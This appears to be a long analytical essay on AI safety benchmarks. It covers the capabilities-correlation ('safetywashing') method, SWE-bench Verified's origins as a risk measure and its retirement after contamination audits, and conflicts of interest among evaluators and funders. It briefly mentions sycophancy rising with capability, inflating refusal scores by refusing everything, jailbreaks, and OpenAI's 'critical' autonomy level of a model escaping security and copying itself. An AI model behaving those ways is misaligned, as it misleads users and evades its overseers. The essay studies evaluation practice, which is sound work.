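Two years earlier, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had warned that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire. For example, a technique that makes a model better at following instructions may prevent some accidents, but it also makes the model more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up development. Safety researchers call such side effects capabilities externalities. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers try to improve the balance between safety and general capability, and gave them a worksheet for analysing how a paper might affect the risk of catastrophe.

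A strict ban on side effects would rule out too much. Companies can't easily sell a model that makes things up or fails on unusual inputs, so almost any work on honesty or reliability makes AI more valuable. The ban is easier to defend if it covers only gains in general abilities such as reasoning. Even then, a method that halves how often a model lies and slightly improves its reasoning might do more good than one with no side effects and almost no benefit. To compare such methods, researchers need to know roughly how much a safety score depends on general capability.

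### How the method works

Ren and colleagues express that dependence as a single number, the capabilities correlation. They calculate it as follows:

1. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks. These include MMLU and MATH, which Hendrycks had helped to create. They analysed 26 chat models, which developers have trained to converse and follow instructions, separately from 27 base models, which have not had that training.
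2. They standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that an easy test and a hard one count on the same scale.
3. They find the first principal component, the set of weights that spreads the models out as much as possible when each model's standardised scores are added up with those weights. (The squares of the weights must sum to one.) If z is a standardised score and w a weight, the capability score of a model is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.
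4. They rank the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. Without ties, this is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

Before the last step they reverse any safety score where a high number means danger, so that higher always means safer.

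The following example uses five invented models, two capability tests and two safety tests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something it has been trained to refuse.

| Invented model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | −1.5 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 30 | −0.5 | 50 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 10 | −1.0 | 35 | 40 |
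| D | 60 | 40 | 1.0 | 45 | 80 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 2.0 | 60 | 60 |

The average score is 50 for knowledge and 30 for maths, and both tests have a standard deviation of 14.1. Model A's standardised scores are −1.41 for knowledge and −0.71 for maths. The weights are always equal when there are only two tests and their scores rise together, so each weight is 0.71. A's capability score is 0.71 × (−1.41) + 0.71 × (−0.71), or −1.5. The capability scores account for 85% of the variance in the two tests.

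From worst to best, the models rank A, C, B, D, E on capability and A, C, D, B, E on truthfulness. Only B and D swap places, so the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For jailbreak resistance, Σd² is 16 and the correlation is 20%. A developer could expect a more capable model to score higher on truthfulness without any safety work, but could not rely on the same for jailbreak resistance.

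In the real data, the first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so one number describes a model's results on the 12 tests fairly well. A commenter on the companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, asked why they hadn't just averaged the scores, and one of the researchers replied that an average would probably have given very similar results.

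### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

The table shows the main results for chat models. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Group | Benchmark | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench, a test of conversation | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena, now LM Arena | 62.1% |
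| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Ethics | ETHICS, on recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| | Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Calibration (compared with accuracy on MMLU) | Brier score | 95.5% |
| | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Robustness | ANLI, misleading language questions | 81.5% |
| | Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Bias | BBQ, questions with a clear answer | 76.8% |
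| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Weapons knowledge (reversed) | WMDP, biology | −87.5% |
| | WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% |
| | WMDP, computer security | −86.0% |

Tests of alignment with human preferences measure how much people like a model's answers, and people tend to prefer answers from more capable models. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong, so a more knowledgeable model tends to score higher whether or not it is honest.

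Calibration is the clearest case because the mathematics explains the result. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of the calibration error and a second term that depends on how often the model is right. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the stronger one. Lower scores are better, so the stronger model appears better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Measuring the calibration error alone avoids this problem.

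A benchmark's makers can't always prevent its misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, has both ambiguous questions and questions with a clear answer. Its makers included the clear ones as an ordinary reading exercise, for comparison. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the clear questions as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

### Why some correlations are negative

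The figures for WMDP are large and negative because the researchers reversed its scores. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, so they gave higher scores to models that know less. A model that knows more about most subjects also knows more about these. Without the reversal, the full test would have an 88.6% correlation with the capability score, higher than MMLU's 83.2%, even though MMLU is part of that score.

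Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing. They are right in that nobody can present a larger model as progress on it, but it has the opposite problem, because a weak model scores very well. WMDP is useful for testing a method that removes dangerous knowledge, provided that researchers compare the same model before and after using the method and check that it has kept its other abilities.

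More capable models were more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to give the answer the user seemed to want. The correlation among base models was almost the same, at −65.6%. This is the most useful warning in the results, because it suggests that sycophancy was getting worse as developers built larger models.

The jailbreak results are less clear. With only 26 models, any correlation between about −39% and 39% could arise by chance. Eight of the 26 also come from one family, Alibaba's Qwen1.5, so they are not independent. The figure of −31.4% therefore doesn't show whether capable chat models are easier to jailbreak. Ren and colleagues say their results generally change little between base and chat models, but the jailbreak correlation among base models was −79.2%. A likely explanation is that weak base models fail to give harmful help because they can't give much help of any kind,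 whereas in chat models the result depends more on how the developer trained them to refuse.

### The advice to work on what scale will not fix

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report how strongly its scores correlate with general capabilities and try to design tests where that correlation is low. They also want developers to stop claiming safety progress based on scores that rise with capability.

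The researchers also give advice on choosing research topics, based on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which observed that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to overtake ingenious methods that don't. They argue that if a safety problem shrinks as models grow, developers will solve it anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that little computing power may be available for safety when it matters most, when AI systems are automating AI research, so nobody should use it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

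This is sound advice about where an extra researcher is likely to make a difference, but it is a weaker guide to which problems are important. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models, so it can't show whether the best one is safe enough. If the error rates of five medical advice systems fell from 50% to 30% in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but the best system would still be dangerous. Developers might eventually get the rate down to 1%, but patients would be using the systems long before then.

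Benchmark scores can also follow general capability because the benchmark doesn't measure the relevant safety property. Ren and colleagues classify GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a test of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They find that GPQA scores have a 77.7% correlation with capability and conclude that the field's tests mostly measure capability. But GPQA's makers intended it for experiments in which people try to get correct answers from a model more expert than they are. The number of questions a model can answer alone is very little evidence of whether such supervision works. The result is a fair objection to reporting GPQA scores as progress on oversight, but not to research on oversight itself.

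The researchers partly concede this. In a footnote to their companion post, they say that a high correlation may mean only that a benchmark does not capture how a safety property could diverge from capability. They also say that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. A test that awarded marks at random, for example, would have a correlation close to zero.

Dangerous-capability evaluations need an exception. Scores on a test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen should rise with capability, and if they don't, the testers should suspect a fault. The companion post distinguishes "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some threshold, from benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, and says the study covers only the second kind. WMDP is diagnostic when a company uses it to find out what a new model knows, but it becomes a target when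 researchers use it to develop a method of removing that knowledge.

### How much depends on the choice of models

The commenter who asked about averaging also pointed out that a correlation across past models depends as much on how AI has been developed as on the test. Newer models are more capable, and their developers may also have put more safety work into them, so capability and safety could rise together without either causing the other. If developers began to remove weapons knowledge from their best models, WMDP's negative correlation would weaken or become positive. The commenter added that a benchmark's maker could deliberately lower its correlation by choosing models with a lot of safety training.

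One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and capability tests and do not establish a cause. He defended them as a practical starting point for finding out which problems will persist, and suggested comparing models trained by the same methods, or even from the same family.

In the invented example, leaving out model A raises the correlation for jailbreak resistance from 20% to 80%, which shows how much one model can matter in a small sample. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that correlations from small samples of real models were also unreliable. They tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides which are unsafe. The ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 85% with MMLU on their first nine models,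 but only 16% on 20 models. An apparent trade-off between that ability and refusing harmful tasks also disappeared, with the correlation going from −64% on seven models to 2% on 18.

Wang and colleagues found that the choice of metric matters just as much. Across the same 20 models, R-Judge's correlation with MMLU was 16% when they scored only the recognition of harmless records, and 71% when they gave equal weight to recognising harmful and harmless ones. The benchmark's official metric is worse than either, because a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. A benchmark's correlation with capabilities depends on the metric and the models, so anyone who reports it should name the metric and list the models.

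In their study, models that refused harmful tasks as agents also tended to resist jailbreaks, even after they adjusted for the models' scores on MMLU and GPQA. The correlation was 0.72, with a wide range of uncertainty from 0.17 to 0.97, but the result suggests that willingness to do harm is a real characteristic of a model, separate from what the model knows.

### Larger studies since 2024

In the most thorough follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others in their own group, which supports Ren and colleagues' main finding. The overall pattern held for models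 from before and after October 2024, so it isn't limited to the older models in the original study.

They also confirm the problem with BBQ. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to accuracy on reasoning benchmarks than to results on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues report that companies often publish no other bias result with a new model. Three of the paper's eleven authors work for Microsoft, but a developer would gain little from a finding that BBQ partly measures reasoning.

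Their study also found that benchmarks tended to agree when they used the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by another AI model. In some comparisons, format mattered more than subject. A high capabilities correlation may therefore reflect a shared format as well as shared content. Format can't fully explain these correlations, because MT-Bench uses AI models as judges and still had a 78.7% correlation with a capability score built largely from short-answer tests.

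Other work casts doubt on treating safety as a single quantity to compare with capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that a single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests did badly on a test of whether they also refuse harmless ones. A developer can't raise a refusal score just by adding computing power, but it can easily do so by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, which is another way to make a model look safer than it is. A low capabilities correlation doesn't prevent this, so refusal scores need to be accompanied by a test of excessive refusal.

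Benchmarks in general have similar problems. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and judged that very few were rigorous. Desai and colleagues found that even "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks ranked models in much the same way. The 2024 finding still describes many safety benchmarks, but the correlation for any one benchmark is a rough estimate that needs to be recalculated as models change.

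### Researchers who build both kinds of test

Several of the benchmarks in the study came from its own authors. ETHICS, which Hendrycks led, had one of the highest correlations with general capability, and results on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs that he and Basart helped to build, had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary image recognition. HarmBench, which the study used to test jailbreaks, and WMDP also came from people at the Center, but the paper treats both as suitable for safety research. Its findings are unfavourable to alignment theory and scalable oversight, approaches that its authors criticise. They had an intellectual stake in that result, as most researchers do, but the models were publicly available and they released their code, so others can check it.

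The study doesn't cover Humanity's Last Exam, which came later, but scores on a test of expert knowledge would almost certainly follow general capability closely. That is fine for a benchmark its makers call a capability benchmark, but people may treat it as safety work because of who made it. Ren and colleagues themselves call this "safety by association", in which research from a safety team or a famous safety researcher counts as safety research by default. They also warn that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants. By their standard, the Center should tell its donors plainly that the exam measures capability and justify it on those grounds.

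The exam can be defended as a diagnostic, but their paper gives a good reason to doubt that a benchmark will stay diagnostic because its makers want it to. It says that instructions for using a test have little force once the test is popular, and gives examples of researchers ignoring them. Hendrycks and Mazeika had earlier written that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and attract large efforts to meet them. They meant this as advice for promoting safety research, but it applies equally to an exam in expert knowledge. The companion post also says that safety researchers can leave properties that improve with scale to capabilities researchers. A safety group that builds a capability benchmark therefore needs to explain what decisions the benchmark will inform and why nobody else would have built it.

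The companion post suggested separating honesty from accuracy. Ren, Hendrycks and others from the same group did so in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark on which a company can't expect to improve its honesty score just by training a bigger model.

A developer that pays for a safety benchmark has a reason to prefer one that its next model will do better on anyway. The benchmark's makers could guard against this by measuring the capabilities correlation on other companies' models before they settle the design, and by keeping the right to publish the result.

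## SWE-bench Verified: a coding benchmark made by OpenAI's own safety team

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. The company's Preparedness team, which tracks whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm, developed it to reliably measure how well a model can program without supervision, but developers soon began using it to show how good their models were. Most of its authors worked for OpenAI, so the conflict of interest comes from employment rather than a contract. Anyone can download the tasks and answers, so no developer has a private copy like the one OpenAI had of FrontierMath.

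### A test for the "medium" level of risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would measure four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Aleksander Madry, then head of preparedness, says in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), "We really need to have science." He later co-authored SWE-bench Verified.

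Each kind of risk had four levels. For model autonomy, the upper three were:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Carry out a chain of actions and acquire resources, or complete well-specified coding tasks in a simple code repository | Release it |
| High | Do open-ended machine-learning work on a real codebase that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Keep developing it, but release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to medium |
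| Critical | Survive and copy itself with little human help, escape OpenAI's security, or do AI research entirely alone | Stop developing it until safeguards reduce the risk to high |

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the test as one of several that OpenAI used to track the medium level of autonomy. Since OpenAI could release a medium-risk model, even a perfect score would not have delayed a launch. The test could only indicate that the high level might be getting closer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in the team's work. SWE-bench Verified therefore began as a measure of a threshold that had little practical effect.

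### How 93 developers screened the tasks

The original SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton released in 2023, draws on bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads one of these, looks through the project's code and changes it. The change must then pass two sets of automatic tests that the model has not seen. One checks whether the change fixes the problem, and the other checks whether it has broken anything else.

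OpenAI found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. A good programmer might have made the setting work, but the hidden test required a warning that the setting was out of date. The warning had to use the exact words the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the model could not read.

OpenAI therefore had people check the tasks:

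1. Its engineers labelled 50 tasks themselves and used them to test applicants. It took on 93 developers with experience of Python.
2. The developers examined 1,699 tasks chosen at random, with three people working separately on each. They rated how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution, both on a scale from 0 to 3. They also estimated how long the fix would take.
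3. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings, and discarded a task if either problem reached 2 or if anyone reported another major fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Unfair tests were the commoner complaint, affecting 61.1% of tasks, while 38.3% had vague descriptions.
4. That left about 540 tasks. OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take over an hour, and filled the remaining places at random to reach 500.

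One objection was enough to remove a task, so the screening was bound to discard some good ones. If three developers each independently objected to 15% of sound tasks, for example, the screening would remove 39% of those tasks. OpenAI accepted this loss to be more confident in the tasks it kept.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, had solved 16% of the original tasks with the best openly available scaffold, and it solved 33.2% of the new set. If the 1,699 tasks were typical of the whole benchmark, these figures imply that it could solve about 8% of the discarded ones, so most of those were very hard or unfair, but some were solvable.

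Some of the increase came from easier tasks, since the screening removed proportionally more of the long ones. But OpenAI also compared tasks of similar estimated length and found that scores had risen within each group, which supports its explanation that the old test had underestimated the models. OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to correct this, since an underestimate is dangerous in a risk assessment and unwelcome to a company that wants to sell the model. The evidence suggests that the correction was justified.

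### A measure of risk that helped to sell models

OpenAI presented the new set as a replacement for the original benchmark, and it caught on quickly. OpenAI wrote in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had become "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases". In *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview for the AI engineering podcast Latent Space, Olivia Watkins of OpenAI's evaluation team called it one of the field's "North Star" coding benchmarks.

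OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report released with those models in April 2025, used one SWE-bench Verified score both to assess risk and to promote a model. OpenAI listed the benchmark as evidence about AI self-improvement, a risk category that had replaced part of an earlier one, model autonomy. In the same passage, it announced that o3 had achieved "a SOTA [state-of-the-art] result of 71%".

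The 71% came from a "helpful-only" version of o3, which does not refuse harmful requests. That is the right version for a risk assessment, because a criminal may find a way around the refusals, but OpenAI didn't sell it. The company also ran only the 477 tasks it had validated on its own computers. If it had run all 500, the score would have been between 68% and 72%, depending on how many of the other 23 the model solved. Earlier OpenAI models used a different scaffold, which may explain some of their lower scores.

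In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, and the differences between new models became tiny. Latent Space's host joked that the companies took turns raising the record by a tenth of a point so that each could claim to have the best coding model. OpenAI was still tracking coding ability under its risk framework then.

Using the same score for risk assessment and a product launch need not distort it, since both call for getting the best possible performance from the model. GPT-4's score on an easier version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, so a careless assessor could have missed most of its ability. The commercial interest becomes a problem when the company has to decide what a high score means. OpenAI wants a model that impresses customers but stays below the level that would require costly safeguards.

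OpenAI decided that o3 was below the high level for self-improvement. It argued that the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were much simpler than the work of a research assistant, and that its models had done poorly on more open-ended tests. This seems reasonable. But o3 had also reproduced 44% of a set of real code changes made by OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI gave no cut-off score alongside its results, so outsiders couldn't tell whether 60% would have changed its decision.

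### Tests of AI research

OpenAI has also built tests of AI research. MLE-bench tests AI agents on machine-learning competitions originally meant for people. PaperBench, which shares several authors with SWE-bench Verified, tests whether agents can reproduce 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. Agents must write the code from scratch and run the experiments, and graders mark the result against 8,316 small requirements. In the April 2025 system card, o4-mini scored 24%, o1 23% and o3 18%.

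These tests are closer to the risk OpenAI describes than fixing bugs is, but people can use them in the same two ways. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines high self-improvement capability as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Many companies would pay for such an assistant. A rising PaperBench score would be a warning sign for the Preparedness team and a selling point for the sales team, and any developer could use the same tasks to find out what to improve.

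Watkins said in the interview that few public tests cover AI research because the best AI code is secret, and a company that built tests from it would probably not release them. Keeping the tests private may limit how much they help competitors, but it also makes the results much harder to check.

### The audits that ended two benchmarks

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had investigated 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution might not include, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description.

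Three reviewers had approved each of these tasks in 2024. Watkins said an unfair test was much easier to notice when a capable model had produced a good solution that failed it. That is plausible, and it suggests that even careful reviewers will miss many faults in a new benchmark.

The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84%. That left little room for improvement above 80.9%. The makers of the original SWE-bench put the limit higher, at 87% to 95%, according to Latent Space. But OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the increase in the best score over six months.

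GPT-5.2 seems to have solved some of these tasks by remembering the original code. One test required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the setting had appeared in a later version of Django, the software project used in the task.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a solution from the task's ID number alone. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions, OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts did not reveal them.

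This is convincing evidence of contamination, though OpenAI published only examples and did not say what share of the tasks each model had memorized. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models were probably already contaminated because they are trained on public code, but developers kept using the scores in launches for another 18 months.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI, the data company that helped build Humanity's Last Exam. Models had memorized much less of it. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents working with a human researcher found faults in 200 tasks, and a group of engineers found faults in 249.

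The model could pass some of the broken tasks. If only 200 were broken, 531 were sound, but the best model's score of 80.3% means that it passed 587, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some tasks had tests so lax that they accepted incomplete solutions, but by the agents' count this was the main fault in only about 30. For others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the code. The errors therefore raised some scores and lowered others, so adjusting for the number of broken tasks is not enough to correct the 80.3%.

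OpenAI carried out both audits itself, although it had models on both leaderboards and a developer might want to discredit a test on which a competitor leads. That doesn't seem to have happened in February, because OpenAI published evidence against its own model and recommended a benchmark on which, according to Latent Space, it was far from the top. But the first audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it would mostly miss tests that were too lax. An outside auditor with no model on the leaderboard should also have examined a random sample of the tasks o3 passed.

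OpenAI also recommended SWE-bench Pro without reporting a comparable check of its tests, and had to withdraw the recommendation within five months. That looks more like haste than self-interest. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which tracks leading models on SWE-bench Pro, has since reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported those scores honestly, but both organisations used the same faulty tasks.

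### Evaluators who work for the developer

An employee who tests a model depends on its developer for a salary, a career and usually shares, and the reporting line adds to that pressure. Under the 2023 framework, the Preparedness team reported to a Safety Advisory Group appointed by OpenAI's leadership. The chief executive or a deputy could decide without the group, although the board could reverse their decisions. The 2025 version kept most of this arrangement.

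However, OpenAI weakened one safeguard by giving itself more say over whether outsiders check its work. In 2023 it promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In 2025 it promised to work with outside testers if it thought a release needed deeper testing and such testing was "available and feasible".

Mia Glaese, who co-wrote SWE-bench Verified, told Latent Space in 2026 that she led the teams for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, for alignment, and for the human experts who help build benchmarks. If a benchmark made Codex look bad, she would be responsible for both the product and the experts who had helped build the test. There is no sign that this overlap affected any result.

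Employees have much better access in return. Preparedness staff can test a model during training, try versions that never refuse, and build tests from private code. They can also read a model's full reasoning, which is how OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had seen the answers. METR, by contrast, had 15 days to test early versions of o3 and o4-mini, and saw only some of OpenAI's internal results. Outside testers are less likely to find an unwelcome result in that time, though they may have more freedom to publish one.

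OpenAI probably learned more about AI self-improvement from the test that used its own code changes than from SWE-bench Verified, because the test's tasks were real work by AI researchers. But no outsider can repeat the test without access to OpenAI's code. OpenAI could let an auditor run it on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement and publish whether the score was correct.

### Shares, salaries and recusal

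Frontier developers often pay staff much of their income in equity. An evaluator with $1 million in shares would lose $50,000 if a report of serious danger delayed a launch and reduced the company's value by 5%. Critics argue that people with this much at stake should not judge whether a model is safe. Evaluators could sell their shares, or refuse them when they take the job. They could also keep running tests but recuse themselves from decisions about risk levels.

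Safety staff at Anthropic who hold equity have publicly defended doing so. Some say they never think about their shares when they argue for something that would cost the company money, but outsiders can't check whether this is true.

Their better argument is that friends, colleagues and the prestige of the job influence them more than money does. Selling shares wouldn't change any of that, and an evaluator paid entirely in cash could still lose her job. But a company can address equity much more easily than friendship, so larger biases aren't a good reason to leave this one alone.

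Others plan to give most of their shares to charity. This removes much of the personal gain, but an employee who hopes to fund good causes still wants the shares to rise. If many colleagues have similar plans, she may want the company to succeed for their sake too.

Another reply is that a warning is more convincing from someone who would lose money if people believed it. That is probably true inside a company, where colleagues know what each of them could lose. It is less true in public, because many people assume that AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful.

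There is also a practical objection. If safety staff had to give up their shares without compensation, they would earn far less than the people building the models, and fewer good researchers would choose safety work. The company can avoid this by paying them the same value in cash. It would have to set the value when it makes the grant, so that later changes in the share price wouldn't affect their pay.

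Paying cash instead of equity seems worthwhile for the few people who write the final assessment of a model's risk, and less important for an engineer who checks whether a bug report is clear. It wouldn't remove the largest financial interests, because OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and executives may hold far more equity than any evaluator. OpenAI could limit everyone's discretion by publishing the scores that would make it treat a model as high risk before it tests the model. OpenAI states in its 2025 framework that it already sets such scores in advance.

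## Does measuring capabilities speed them up? Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey

In the summer of 2023 Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, planned to pay researchers to build harder tests of AI agents. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought this would do harm, because the world wasn't ready for it, but that the benefits of better measurement would outweigh the harm. To find out whether others agreed, she sent a survey to 47 senior people who had worked full-time for years on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. She published the answers in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (2023). An RFP, or request for proposals, is a funder's public invitation to apply for grants.

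### What the respondents said

Cotra tried to survey people from the main schools of thought, including academics, policy specialists, company staff and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is unusually pessimistic about controlling advanced AI. She gave them a one-page summary of the risks and benefits and a longer description of the projects she hoped to fund. Thirty of the 47 replied. The main question was whether the call for proposals would be good or bad overall, leaving aside anything else she might do with her time.

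| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Many respondents found the question hard. When Cotra asked for their first instinct, 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn. The survey defined "positive" as about as confident as the respondent ever got in debates about AI strategy, so it was a weaker endorsement than it may seem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, chose "positive" but wrote that he wasn't confident the project would do more good than harm. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do.

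Cotra ran the survey to guard against the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several people can take an action alone, so one person's misjudgment is enough to make it happen. Suppose ten funders are considering a harmful project, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If they vote first and follow the majority, the chance that they fund it falls below 1%.

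Cotra therefore wanted to know whether most informed people would stop her if they could, and they clearly wouldn't. Of the 47 people, 25 were in favour, which is a majority even if all 17 who didn't reply were opposed. But a vote protects against the curse only if the voters make different mistakes. People who read the same forums and work for the same few organisations could all be wrong for the same reason.

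Critics objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra chose the respondents, told them in her first sentence that she wanted to launch the project, and could see who gave each answer. She also had a lot of influence over grants in a field where many organisations depended on Open Philanthropy. The respondents who let her publish their names include her husband Paul Christiano and her colleagues Luke Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel.

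These criticisms are fair, but they probably don't change the result. An anonymous survey run by someone else would have been easy to run. Even if Christiano, Muehlhauser and Zabel all voted in favour, so did 22 of the other 27 respondents. Cotra had also picked a population likely to worry about faster AI, and machine-learning researchers in general would probably have worried less.

Cotra declared one conflict of interest. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, whose tests of agents were a model for the grants, so she barred ARC Evals, which later became METR, from applying. This addressed the funding conflict but not METR's influence on the programme. Open Philanthropy cited METR's task suite as an example of what it wanted and pointed applicants to METR's format for writing tasks. Cotra later took a job at METR.

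The exclusion may not have held. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy said that testers had already used several benchmarks funded by the 2023 call, and it listed METR's tasks in a footnote as one of three examples. Either METR received money through the 2023 call or the footnote is loosely worded. A full list of the grants would show which.

### How a test can speed up development

Christiano argued for publishing measurements of AI in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which he wrote at the request of the ARC Evals team. He and Cotra accepted that such information can speed up development. A developer can use a test for hill-climbing. Investors who had underestimated AI may put more money into it when they see a high score. A low score can also give researchers a clear goal.

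AI developers compete over tenths of a point on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that they respond to such goals. But they might have progressed just as quickly without the benchmark, since they already had a strong commercial reason to improve their models' coding.

The grants could also advance AI more directly. Benchmark makers have to build a reasonably good agent to find out what a model can do as one, and others can copy that agent. Max Nadeau, who worked on the programme, acknowledged this in a webinar for applicants but expected most of the effort to go into measurement. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* (2024) objected that two of the grants had gone to professors who develop agents. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, a co-author of SWE-bench. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for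 a project led by Graham Neubig to benchmark office and software work. Neubig had co-founded a company that builds an AI software developer.

The call excluded projects mainly about designing better agents. Its examples of ineligible work included ReAct and Reflexion, two designs from papers Narasimhan had co-written, so the rule evidently applied to projects, not people. That seems reasonable, because people who build agents know how to test them, and a funder can easily see whether they have delivered a benchmark. Still, the money may pay for staff and tools that a laboratory also uses for other work.

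Oliver Habryka of LessWrong suggested a more useful limit in his survey response. He would have opposed a $5 million training run that taught a leading model to act in many game environments, but thought runs costing less than about $1 million were probably worthwhile.

### Why frequent private scores help more than one published score

How much a test helps a developer depends on how often the developer can run it. Suppose a developer tries 100 changes to a model before its next release. Half would raise the model's true success rate on some kind of task by one percentage point and half would lower it by one, but the developer doesn't know which are which.

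A developer with no test of its own might release the model with all 100 changes, and on average the gains and losses cancel out. An outside tester then publishes a score much like the last one. The developer learns that the changes made little difference overall, but not which ones to keep.

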